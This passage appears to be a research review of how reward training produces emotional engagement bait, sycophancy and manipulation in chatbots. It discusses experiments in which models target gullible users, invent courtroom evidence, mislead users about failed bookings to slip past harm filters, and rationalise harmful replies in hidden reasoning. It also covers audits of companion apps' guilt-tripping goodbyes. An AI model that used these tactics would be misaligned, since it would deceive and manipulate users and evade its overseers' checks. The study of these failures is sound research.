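In follow-up tests, half of the users rewarded harmful replies and were identifiable in the notes only by a preference for red over blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the notes about gullibility. Without notes, and with identical opening messages from both groups, the model had to rely on what users wrote next. It behaved harmfully in about 75% of conversations with the susceptible group and 20% of those with the others.

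Targeting of this kind is evidence of intent, if intent means only systematic, adaptive behaviour. When Williams and colleagues gave the trained models a hidden scratchpad for reasoning, they found some open strategizing, but more often they found reasons why the rewarded reply was right for the user. A developer who searched the reasoning only for admissions of manipulation would miss many cases.

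### Safeguards that failed or moved the problem

The first safeguard was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even at 75% of the total, this data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on public tests. On one test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.14 and the therapy-talk model trained with added safety data scored 0.06, although it still encouraged harm in therapy talk. The model that targeted 2% of users scored 0.13, too close to the original's score to tell the two models apart.

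Public tests can miss the behaviour because they seldom contain the cues that trigger it. A developer can look for it in conversations like those used for training, but outsiders usually don't have such conversations.

The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the model learned from them. The researchers tried giving the filter a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best across the four settings, and they failed in two ways.

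In booking conversations, the filter caught false claims that a reservation had succeeded. The model then learned to talk users out of booking. When the booking tool failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. That reply contains no obvious lie, and it uses a doubt the user had already raised. The deception would also be harder for the user to discover than an invented reservation.

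In therapy talk and political questions, the filter identified most of the harmful replies, yet the model still learned to write them. The model trained only on borderline replies that had passed the filter, but the more indulgent of these earned better ratings. It appears to have extended that pattern to replies far worse than any it had trained on. Removing the most overwrought answers may therefore not be enough to prevent emotional bait if slightly heated answers are still rated above calm ones. A filter on finished replies would have worked better in these two settings, since the judge could identify the extreme cases.

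### Persuading a simulated juror

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for changing a simulated juror's beliefs. The model played the prosecutor in cases drawn from records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, a London court. It had three turns to persuade the juror to convict, using a fixed list of evidence. Its reward was mainly the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

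With a stubborn juror who started at 10%, training raised the juror's final probability from 59% to 96% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 47% to 96% for one with 8 billion. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also pressed the juror more directly, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". The smaller model invented evidence in nearly every trial with the stubborn juror, compared with 73% of trials with a neutral one, so an audience that is harder to persuade may lead a model to use worse methods.

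Across 8,800 transcripts, logical appeals were associated with larger changes of belief, but so were misrepresentation and pressure, and the reward did not distinguish between these methods. Training also made the models worse at recognizing invented claims as false, so not all of them were deliberate lies.

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies. Listing acceptable and unacceptable methods in the prompt helped at first, as did training on clean examples beforehand, but most of the benefit wore off during reinforcement learning. Models trained to spot invented claims learned to do so almost perfectly, but barely changed how they argued. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unacceptable method did reduce the use of such methods. With the penalty, models given the list but no clean examples used 55–57% fewer of them than at the start, but their persuasiveness rose by only about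 a quarter, compared with three quarters or more under the original reward. Pressure fell more than falsehood did, which is mildly encouraging for reducing emotional bait, since it resembles pressure more than falsehood.

### Conversation length and return visits

None of these experiments rewarded the number of messages or return visits, the signals most likely to reinforce teaser endings. Williams and colleagues tried to optimize ratings over conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than with one or two turns. They attribute this to the weakness of their method, so the result doesn't show that optimizing over longer conversations is safe.

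*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined how many messages followed different kinds of statement. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. By the covariance rule, a model rewarded for conversation length would learn to express romantic interest and claim sentience if doing so led to longer conversations. But people who are already attached to a chatbot may both talk longer and invite romantic replies, so the correlation may overstate the replies' effect.

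Researchers are also building rewards from real engagement. *RLNVR* (2025), which proposes training on noisy feedback from real platforms, warns that a model trained only on engagement may learn to write sensational or clickbait content, and recommends adding quality constraints. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator built from a platform's records of 636 million engagement events by 2.5 million users. It uses a person's history to predict their reaction to a new item, and that prediction can serve as a reward. Such a simulator should imitate real behaviour better than film characters do, but it would also reproduce impulsive behaviour, including clicks that people regret.

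### How far to trust simulated audiences

A simulated audience may like a message because it resembles the audience model's own writing. El and Zou raise this possibility, but they tested it with people only for sales. The risk is greater for flattery, which LLM judges favoured much more than people did in the rewriting study by Bharadwaj's team. An experiment that used such judges as its audience could produce a model that flatters more than real users want.

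Experiments with simulated readers may also underestimate how well fear and guilt keep real people engaged, because simulated readers don't lie awake after a frightening answer and can't feel guilty about leaving. Real customers, however, can look up a product and punish a false claim, which El and Zou note might reduce some of the harms they found.

Training also tends to exploit an audience's weaknesses. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small LLM judge raised their scores with very long replies, repeated affirmation, excessive politeness and needless clarifying questions. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these tricks but introduced others. All the tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5. Several of them look like engagement bait, but here they came from a flaw in the judge. A researcher who found them after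 training with simulated users would need to test them on people before concluding that real users reward them.

The judges that measure harm add further uncertainty. El and Zou checked each of their five measures by hand on only ten positive and ten negative examples, too few to detect a false alarm rate of a few percent, which would be as large as most of the rates in their results. They ran the checks three times, which captures variation in the judge but not between training runs. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the judge often missed encouragement to overeat or overspend unless it was told that the user was gullible. Wei and colleagues used the same model as juror and as auditor, so a misleading argument that fooled the juror might also have escaped the audit.

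These weaknesses cast more doubt on the sizes of the effects than on the basic finding. Three teams used different rewards, models and tasks, and each found that training on an audience's approval or belief could increase dishonest or harmful text, even when the instructions asked for honesty. It is still an inference that such training also makes text more emotionally arousing, and the best evidence for it is the rise in populist language.

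### What a decisive experiment would measure

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same questions, each with a different reward from real users: thumbs-up clicks, conversation length, return visits, or a rating several days later of whether the answer helped. It would also need a copy trained on a reward unrelated to tone, because any further training may change how a model writes. The copies should end up at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Otherwise, differences between them could come from how strongly each was trained rather than from its reward.

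The main outcome would be how emotionally arousing the answers are, scored by readers who don't know which copy wrote them. The readers would score valence and teaser endings separately. The questions should include some that call for alarm, such as the biopsy patient's fever, and some that don't, such as her ordinary wait. A model that became more alarming only about the fever would have improved.

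Before training, researchers could measure whether the model's more heated answers scored higher on each reward, then use the covariance rule to predict which copies would become more heated. If a copy became more heated when the rule predicted no change, something other than the reward would be responsible. Detecting a rise in heated answers from 20% to 23% would require roughly 2,900 answers from each copy, which takes little compute. Repeating every training run several times would take more, but without repetition, a difference between two copies could be due to chance variation between runs.

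The last step would be to randomly assign the answers to new people and ask them the next day how anxious they were and whether they had learned what they needed. Low-stakes questions would limit the risk to participants but would make fear and guilt harder to study. The analysis would have to look at susceptible users separately, because an average can look harmless even when a model manipulates one user in fifty, which would be only 200 people among 10,000 participants.

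## Live tests and audits of deployed chatbots

A company can measure how strongly real users reward emotional hooks by randomly assigning them different versions of a deployed chatbot. Simulated users can't show this. If the versions differ only in the reward used to train them, that reward is the likely cause of any difference in how they write. Among the best-documented cases, only Meta's training on heart reactions comes close to this standard. In an earlier test by Chai Research, a reward model picked the chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot itself. The remaining cases, a withdrawn update and several audits, are good evidence of how chatbots behave but much weaker evidence of why they behave that way.

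### Choosing replies that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tuned GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, on novels because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. Then they trained a small reward model on the behaviour of the app's users. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging only if the user sent another message after it.

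The app then used best-of-N selection, showing the highest-scoring of four candidate replies at each turn. If a fifth of the candidates contained a hook, and those always outscored the rest, 59% of the replies shown would contain one.

With 12 million training examples, the method lengthened conversations by 51%. Irvine and colleagues also tested three reward models in a 30-day trial on new users. One predicted whether the user would continue, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different version, and the third whether both would happen. The table shows the changes relative to using no reward model.

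| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest extra users. All three models cut requests for a different version of a reply by about 8%, so differences in how often users rejected replies can't explain the gap in retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the ranking isn't certain. But the result suggests that conversation length is an unreliable guide to whether people will return, even for a company that cares only about keeping them.

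Star ratings were less useful. About 84% of ratings on the app were the maximum of four stars, so the few bad ones contained most of the information. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, while models trained to predict at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 9% and 10%, respectively.

The paper is good evidence that rewarding engagement works commercially. But its tests measured users' behavior and not the content of the replies, so they don't show which kinds of writing made it work, such as whether the winning replies were more emotional or used more teasers. The paper is also unfinished in places and has an X where some results should be.

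### Meta's training on heart reactions

Meta went further and changed the chatbot itself. Users of its assistant, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to attach a heart, and about one reply in a thousand receives one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts, using a set of a million replies in which they had raised the share with hearts to 10%.

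They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the assistant. People whose share of replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up clicks, the odds were 5% higher. Both are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may give more hearts and come back more.

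Han and colleagues then tuned three copies of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The copies had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Meta randomly assigned each user to one of the copies, and each copy answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
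| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Follow-up questions, relative to baseline | – | About half | About half |

The gains are small in absolute terms. Out of a million replies, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate model 1,097 and the aggressive model 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate model's increase runs from under 1% to about 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats each prompt as independent even though one person may send many.

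The clearest change in the writing was a more cheerful tone. Replies used more exclamation marks, and a sentiment classifier rated them as more positive. Their average length changed by no more than 2%. The extra exclamation marks suggest higher emotional arousal, but the classifier measured only valence. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users probably care most about how a reply makes them feel.

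The rise in "bye" shows how training with a reward model can reinforce a sign of satisfaction as if it were the cause. Users often gave a heart when ending a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training then made the chatbot say goodbye when nobody was leaving. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive model wished the person well and said goodbye repeatedly. Per million replies, it received about 280 more hearts than the baseline and wrote about 20,800 more replies containing "bye".

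Both heart-trained models also produced roughly half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?" In one comparison, a user told the chatbot that the day was going badly. The baseline reply ended with a question about what was on the user's mind. The reward model gave a higher score to a reply that described tough times as temporary and introduced a list of resources for support. Han and colleagues attribute the higher score partly to the lack of a follow-up question.

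So the approval signal determines which hook a model learns. Rewarding hearts favoured warm farewells, while under Chai's reward for another message, the last reply before someone leaves would be a failure. If the woman waiting for her biopsy result asked about the procedure, a model trained for hearts might wish her a wonderful day while she still had questions, and one trained for conversation length might hint at a detail that most patients discover too late. Testing only for teaser endings would make the first model look like an improvement, even if it had become less helpful.

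The aggressive model's score on Meta's own helpfulness measure fell by 16%, and both heart-trained models scored worse on safety. Yet Meta writes in the paper's introduction that the 28% rise in hearts came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The size of the helpfulness loss is hard to judge because Meta trained the helpfulness reward model on pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, which fixes only the differences between scores. Adding the same number to every score would change the percentage without changing which answers score higher.

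The heart reward also had faults that the safety and helpfulness rewards had to offset. It sometimes penalized appropriate refusals, since people tend not to react positively to them, and it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Lowering its weight limited the damage but didn't remove it. Even at a weight of 0.1, where Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking, the share of replies containing "bye" nearly tripled and the number of follow-up questions fell by half.

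The three models differed only in the weight on hearts, so the test shows that training on an approval signal caused the brighter tone and the farewells. There was only one model at each weight, so chance variation between training runs could account for part of the differences. But chance is unlikely to explain why hearts, "bye" messages and the loss of helpfulness all grew with the weight. Hearts were both the training reward and the main measure of success, so their rise mainly shows that the training worked and doesn't establish whether users were better off.

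### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar mistake on a larger scale. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out an updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI called the changes to the model's responses subtle and said the model was now "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before the user's message, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

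The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with memory changes and fresher data. According to OpenAI, each change looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI admitted that the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. This makes the episode relevant to emotional engagement bait, because a chatbot that joins in a user's anger raises emotional arousal even if it praises no one. OpenAI didn't publish how often this happened before or after the update.

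OpenAI's model did well on standard evaluations before release, and the small group of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to check their impressions against. It released the model based on the users' positive response and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI's live test was poorly suited to catching the problem. The company uses such tests to compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If training on thumbs-up clicks makes a model too agreeable, the model will still tend to score well on a test that counts those clicks. Meta's test had the same weakness, but its researchers also read the replies and so noticed the goodbyes.

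Journalists have described more specific warnings than OpenAI has. The Decoder, summarizing *New York Times* reporting, writes that the version, known internally as HH, won the live tests because users returned more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, but managers approved it anyway. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, people who read the answers had concerns that the usage figures did not reflect.

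The rollback is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the sudden change, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and its explanation doesn't describe a model with the other changes but without that signal. The Decoder notes that the March version that replaced the update also had problems with sycophancy. The *New York Times* investigation, republished as The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), dates one of the first signs of trouble to March, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders were receiving emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Those people's conversations with ChatGPT took place before the thumbs signal was added in April, so it can't have caused them.

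OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when live tests look good. It also planned to change its training techniques and system prompts, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. By OpenAI's account, the emergency prompt change on the Sunday night removed much of the harm before the old model returned, although the fault had arrived with a newly trained model.

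### Teaser endings in ChatGPT

Less than a year later, users complained on Twitter that ChatGPT was ending its answers with clickbait. On 16 March 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models in ChatGPT, that "reduces teaser-style phrasing". OpenAI's examples included "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…".

Some users blamed reinforcement learning for engagement bait. A researcher who was about to join the AI safety organization Apollo Research disagreed in a blog post, *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*. The researcher ran several GPT-5 models without a system prompt and asked them "How can I rake my yard?", a question known to produce teasers on the ChatGPT website. None of the 450 answers contained engagement bait.

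A second test used questions from Alpaca Eval, a public set of everyday requests, and eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An LLM judge flagged three of the 864 answers as bait, but the researcher read them and decided that none were. If the answers are independent, finding no bait in 450 answers to the raking question means that the true rate for that question is very probably below 0.7%. The limits are looser for individual models. GPT-5.3, for example, gave only 126 answers in the second test, so its rate on those questions could be as high as about 2%.

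The results make it unlikely that these models end ordinary answers with teasers regardless of their instructions. But the researcher never tested the system prompt that ChatGPT was using, so the results don't show whether the teasers came from that prompt, the website's other settings or a slightly different version of the model.

Training could be responsible for the teasers even if they appeared only with the deployed prompt. The models trained by Williams and colleagues encouraged harm mainly when notes described the user as gullible, so a tester who left out the notes might have seen much less of this behaviour. Similarly, a model trained on real ChatGPT conversations could learn to write teasers only when it receives ChatGPT's instructions. The blog post contains a similar concession, that a latent property from reinforcement learning may have made the behaviour easy to trigger.

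Timing is the post's best evidence for a change of prompt. Teasers seemed to appear in several models at once and disappear from all of them together. The researcher still got them on the website on 16 March but not on 17 March. Changing one shared prompt is a simpler explanation than retraining several models to write teasers in the same week. However, the researcher based the start date on when people began complaining on Twitter, and one popular complaint can prompt others to post about teasers they had noticed earlier. The researcher calls this part of the argument speculative.

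The speed of the repair is weaker evidence, since OpenAI had used a prompt to reduce the faults of the retrained GPT-4o within days. OpenAI's description of the March change is also mild evidence for the opposite conclusion. The company called it an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, whereas in January it had labelled a change to GPT-5.2's personality a system prompt update, though it may not use these labels consistently. Another update to GPT-5.3 Instant, on 3 March, had reduced "unnecessary dead ends" in conversation. A model discouraged from dead ends might well end more answers with a hook, but OpenAI has published nothing that connects the two.

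The finding of zero also depends on what counts as bait, because the researcher put answers that offered to do extra related work in a separate category. GPT-5.4 mini made such offers in 71% of its answers and GPT-5.4 nano in 57%, compared with 6–19% for the other six models. OpenAI's own examples of teaser-style phrasing include "If you want…", which could introduce either an honest offer or a teaser. The biopsy patient would know exactly what she was being offered if the model wrote "If you want, I can list questions for your clinic", but not if it wrote "If you want, I can tell you the one question most patients forget". A model that already ends most answers with an offer would need only a small change to make the offer vague, and a prompt could cause that change.

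Separating the explanations would take two comparisons. Anyone with the deployed prompt could run the same model with and without it, then remove one instruction at a time. OpenAI could also give that prompt to versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning. If teasers appeared only with the prompt and only in the later version, both the prompt and the training would have contributed. Until someone makes these comparisons, a prompt remains a plausible cause of the March teasers, and the episode is weak evidence for or against training as a cause.

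### How companion apps answer a goodbye

The manipulative goodbyes in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues came from real apps. Before the experiment, the researchers found that people said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those in two other collections. The share rose above half in very long conversations. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to announce that they are leaving, which gives an app a chance to stop them.

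They then audited six popular companion apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two coders classified each companion's reply to the goodbye. The replies were real, but the goodbyes came from GPT-4o rather than from people trying to leave, although the paper's abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells".

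The coders found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline rate of 37% excludes Flourish and drops to 31% when it is included.

The next table combines this audit with two experiments. The second column gives each tactic's share of the manipulative replies. These shares add up to more than 100% because a reply could use more than one tactic. The third column gives the average number of messages people sent after the companion replied to their goodbye. The last column comes from a later experiment with 1,137 people and shows how strongly they intended to stop using a fictional app, on a scale from 0 to 100.

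| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies | Further messages | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claiming that the user's departure hurts the bot | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressing the user to answer a question | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hinting at something the user would miss | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraining the user, as in grabbing an arm | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
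| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Plain reply | – | 0.23 | 46 |

The apps' most common tactic was among the least effective at drawing further messages, and the teaser was only the fourth most common. If the apps had efficiently optimized their replies for further messages, teasers would probably have dominated. The experiment used only one example of each tactic, so other examples might rank differently. Still, the pattern looks more like chatbots copying how clingy characters talk in fiction than like the result of well-aimed training.

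Chai's result is hard to explain by engagement training alone. The company had published a method for choosing replies that keep people talking, yet its app had the lowest manipulation rate of the five that showed any. Chai may have stopped using the method before the audit. The method may also have favoured replies that keep users engaged during a conversation rather than at the end of it.

The audit does not establish why Flourish behaved differently from the other apps. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the reason is that its makers designed it for well-being rather than retention. That is plausible, but Flourish also differs from the other apps in its model, instructions and users. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the audit used popular characters, and a character described as possessive may object to a goodbye even if the model was not trained to do so. Running the same characters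 on differently trained models would help separate these explanations.

The follow-up experiments better show how users are affected. In a third study, 1,160 people talked to a companion chatbot for 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The teaser prolonged the conversation equally well after both, so a chatbot doesn't need to build a relationship before a teaser works, although making users feel guilty might still require one. People who saw the teaser were more curious about what the bot would say next, scoring about 68 out of 100 compared with about 51 after a plain reply, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing more than the others did.

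In the experiment on continued use, people imagined receiving one of the replies. Those who read about the bot's hurt feelings or the grabbed arm became much more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others. Those who read the teaser did not, even though they rated it as more manipulative than the plain reply. They were slightly less inclined to quit than readers of the plain reply, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

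Training on return visits might therefore discourage guilt and coercion but have no effect on teasers, or even encourage them. These results measure what people intended to do after reading a single exchange, and people who saw the same teaser every evening might tire of it. But a company that relied on complaints and lost customers to find harmful hooks would probably miss teasers, the hook that works best. Asking people directly whether a reply felt manipulative did detect teasers.

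### Sycophancy when people ask what to do

Many people ask general assistants for personal advice, though most don't use chatbots as companions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. After keeping one conversation per user, the researchers found about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. Another Claude model judged whether Claude's answers were sycophantic.

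It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. About 12% of the requests were about relationships, so these accounted for roughly a third of the sycophantic conversations. In a typical case, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

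People also pushed back on Claude's answers more often when discussing relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Anthropic suggests that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard to stay neutral under such pressure. The figures don't test that explanation, and people may push back more in conversations where neutrality is already difficult, such as those about a painful breakup.

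The audit measured sycophancy rather than emotional engagement bait. It would count a calm endorsement of a bad decision, but it could miss a frank answer that ended by hinting at a secret. Its rates can't be compared directly with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found for 11 models on forum posts, because those posts all described people others had judged to be at fault, while Anthropic's sample included ordinary requests where agreeing with the user may have been right.

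Anthropic then used the patterns it had found to write artificial conversations about relationships, in which users criticized Claude's first assessment or supplied a lot of one-sided detail. During training, Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. To test the result, the researchers had newer models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved on subjects the new training hadn't covered.

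The researchers don't claim that the artificial conversations caused the improvement, because much else changed between the two models. Isolating their effect would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without those conversations, as Meta did with its baseline for hearts, but the researchers had no such copy. The test conversations could also have exaggerated the improvement if some came from Opus 4.6 itself, because they would then include answers that were worse than usual for that model by chance.

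## Measuring affective manipulation in model text

The audits of deployed chatbots counted exclamation marks, manipulative goodbyes, teaser endings and one-sided agreement. None of these counts is a general measure of affective manipulation, which depends on whether an emotional sentence serves the reader. Researchers often can't tell this from the words alone, so they also use LLM judges, comparisons between two wordings, the model's internal activity, and reports from people who read the replies.

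### Word lists and classifiers

The simplest way to measure emotion in a reply is to look up a score for each word and average the scores. The NRC VAD Lexicon, which the computational linguist Saif Mohammad published in 2018, scores about 20,000 English words for valence, arousal and dominance (how much a word suggests being in control). Trained classifiers take whole sentences as input, so they handle phrases like "not afraid" better. They output an emotion label or a position on the same scales.

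Suppose a man writes that his brother died yesterday. One reply might be:

> I'm so sorry. A sudden death is a devastating shock, and nothing you feel tonight is wrong.

Another might be:

> A sudden death is a devastating shock, and there is one thing nobody tells the family. Shall I go on?

Both replies contain the same four high-arousal words. If the list scores "sudden" at 0.75, "death" at 0.60, "devastating" at 0.85 and "shock" at 0.80, a program that averages these scores gives both replies 0.75. A classifier would probably label both as grief. Only the second reply withholds something, and neither the program nor the classifier measures that.

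Hasan, Soumik and Shahid (2026), in *Emotion-Aware Clickbait Attack in Social Media*, tried to capture withholding with a curiosity-gap score. For a text with valence $V$, arousal $A$ and dominance $D$, each between 0 and 1, the score is

$$CG = A(1-D) + V$$

The first term is high when a text is stirring but leaves the reader without control or resolution. The second term is based on the assumption that pleasant wording draws people in, but each positive word in an Upworthy headline slightly reduced clicks.

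The two replies have the same emotional words, so they get the same curiosity-gap score. With a valence of 0.15 and a dominance of 0.35, that score is $0.75 \times 0.65 + 0.15$, or about 0.64. A message congratulating someone on a newborn, with a valence of 0.95 and both other scores at 0.70, would get 1.16. By this formula, the congratulations are much more likely to arouse curiosity than the teaser.

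Hasan and colleagues scored clickbait and rewrites of it, but did not score harmless emotional messages for comparison or test whether higher-scoring text made people more curious. Their formula for the change in score subtracts the rewrite's score from the original post's, so a rewrite that raises the score gets a negative number. Yet they describe a large positive number as characteristic of clickbait.

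Word lists and classifiers are more useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts. For instance, Meta's sentiment classifier detected a more positive tone in the models it had trained on heart reactions. But someone still has to read the replies to judge whether a change in tone is an improvement.

### What four benchmarks count as a violation

An LLM judge can read the user's message along with the reply, so it can in principle distinguish condolence from engagement bait. Its ratings depend on the scoring instructions, or rubric, and four well-known benchmarks use quite different rubrics.

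*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for six "dark patterns", including user retention and sycophancy. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses prompts modelled on Reddit posts to test how models respond to people who treat them as companions. HumaneBench, from the group Building Humane Technology, scores models on principles that include respecting user attention, according to TechCrunch's *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human well-being*. In Paech's *Spiral-Bench*, another language model plays a suggestible user who drifts towards delusion. The last column of the table applies each rubric to the baiting biopsy answer.

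| Benchmark | Test material | Violations closest to engagement bait | Would the baiting biopsy answer count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkBench | 660 single prompts | Fostering a sense of friendship | Probably not, since it offers no friendship |
| INTIMA | 368 single prompts | Keeping the user engaged beyond answering or clarifying | Yes, because of the teaser |
| HumaneBench | 800 prompts, with and without instructions to ignore the principles | Failing to respect the user's attention | Probably, because of the teaser |
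| Spiral-Bench | 30 conversations of 20 turns | Emotional escalation, praise, claims of consciousness | Probably, but only because of the added fear |

DarkBench reported user retention in 77% of replies on average across 14 models, from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. But the prompts in this category are requests for friendship and emotional support. In one, the user describes a terrible day and says "i could really use a friend right now". A kind reply could count as a violation even if it suited the person. Sycophancy appeared in only 13% of replies, but the prompts for it were about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, so the figure is weak evidence of how often models flatter users.

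In INTIMA, all four models encouraged companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Gemma-3 did so most and Phi-4 least, with o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in between. INTIMA's retention label also covers follow-up questions that go beyond what the user needs to know, and a judge has to guess that need from a single message.

HumaneBench covered 15 models. ForkLog reports that ten of them shifted to harmful behaviour when told to ignore humane principles, while GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not. That result mostly measures how easily an operator can corrupt a model. The finding most relevant to engagement bait is that even without such instructions, models encouraged people to keep chatting after hours of conversation.

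The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes major differences between models, but these scores depend on the simulated user's persona. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well in the post's own tests, which used other personas.

Most of these scores date from 2025 and describe older models. *DelusionEval* (2026), which is based on real episodes of psychological harm, found that newer or larger models did not consistently show fewer behaviours linked to delusion. It also found that longer conversations substantially increased the rate of harmful responses, an increase that single-prompt tests such as DarkBench and INTIMA can't detect.

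A benchmark score may also not apply to the product people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, some on the chat website and some through the API, and found very different results between the two. Benchmarks normally use the API, so they would miss a fault caused by the website's system prompt.

### How well judges agree with people

Kran and colleagues had three people label 1,680 examples and compared their labels with those of three LLM judges. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For sycophancy, kappa was 0.73 for GPT-4o, 0.57 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.27 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

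Gemini flagged only 35% of the examples that people had marked as sycophantic, even though its labels matched theirs 89% of the time. The published figures imply that people marked only about 8% of all the examples, so a judge that never flagged anything would have matched their labels about 92% of the time.

For user retention, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.72, but the judges made different mistakes. GPT-4o found 95% of the replies that people had marked and, by the same kind of calculation, flagged about a third of those they hadn't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged only about a tenth of the unmarked replies but missed 24% of the marked ones. A model's score therefore depends heavily on the judge. GPT-4's user retention rate is 65% in the main results but 27% in another set of judge labels in the appendix.

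Agreement among judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because judges can share the same mistakes. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused INTIMA's labels with three judges, which rated each behaviour as low, medium or high. All three ratings differed in only about 1.57% of cases, but even random ratings would all differ only 22% of the time. Kaffee and colleagues used a single judge and reported no check of its labels against human ones.

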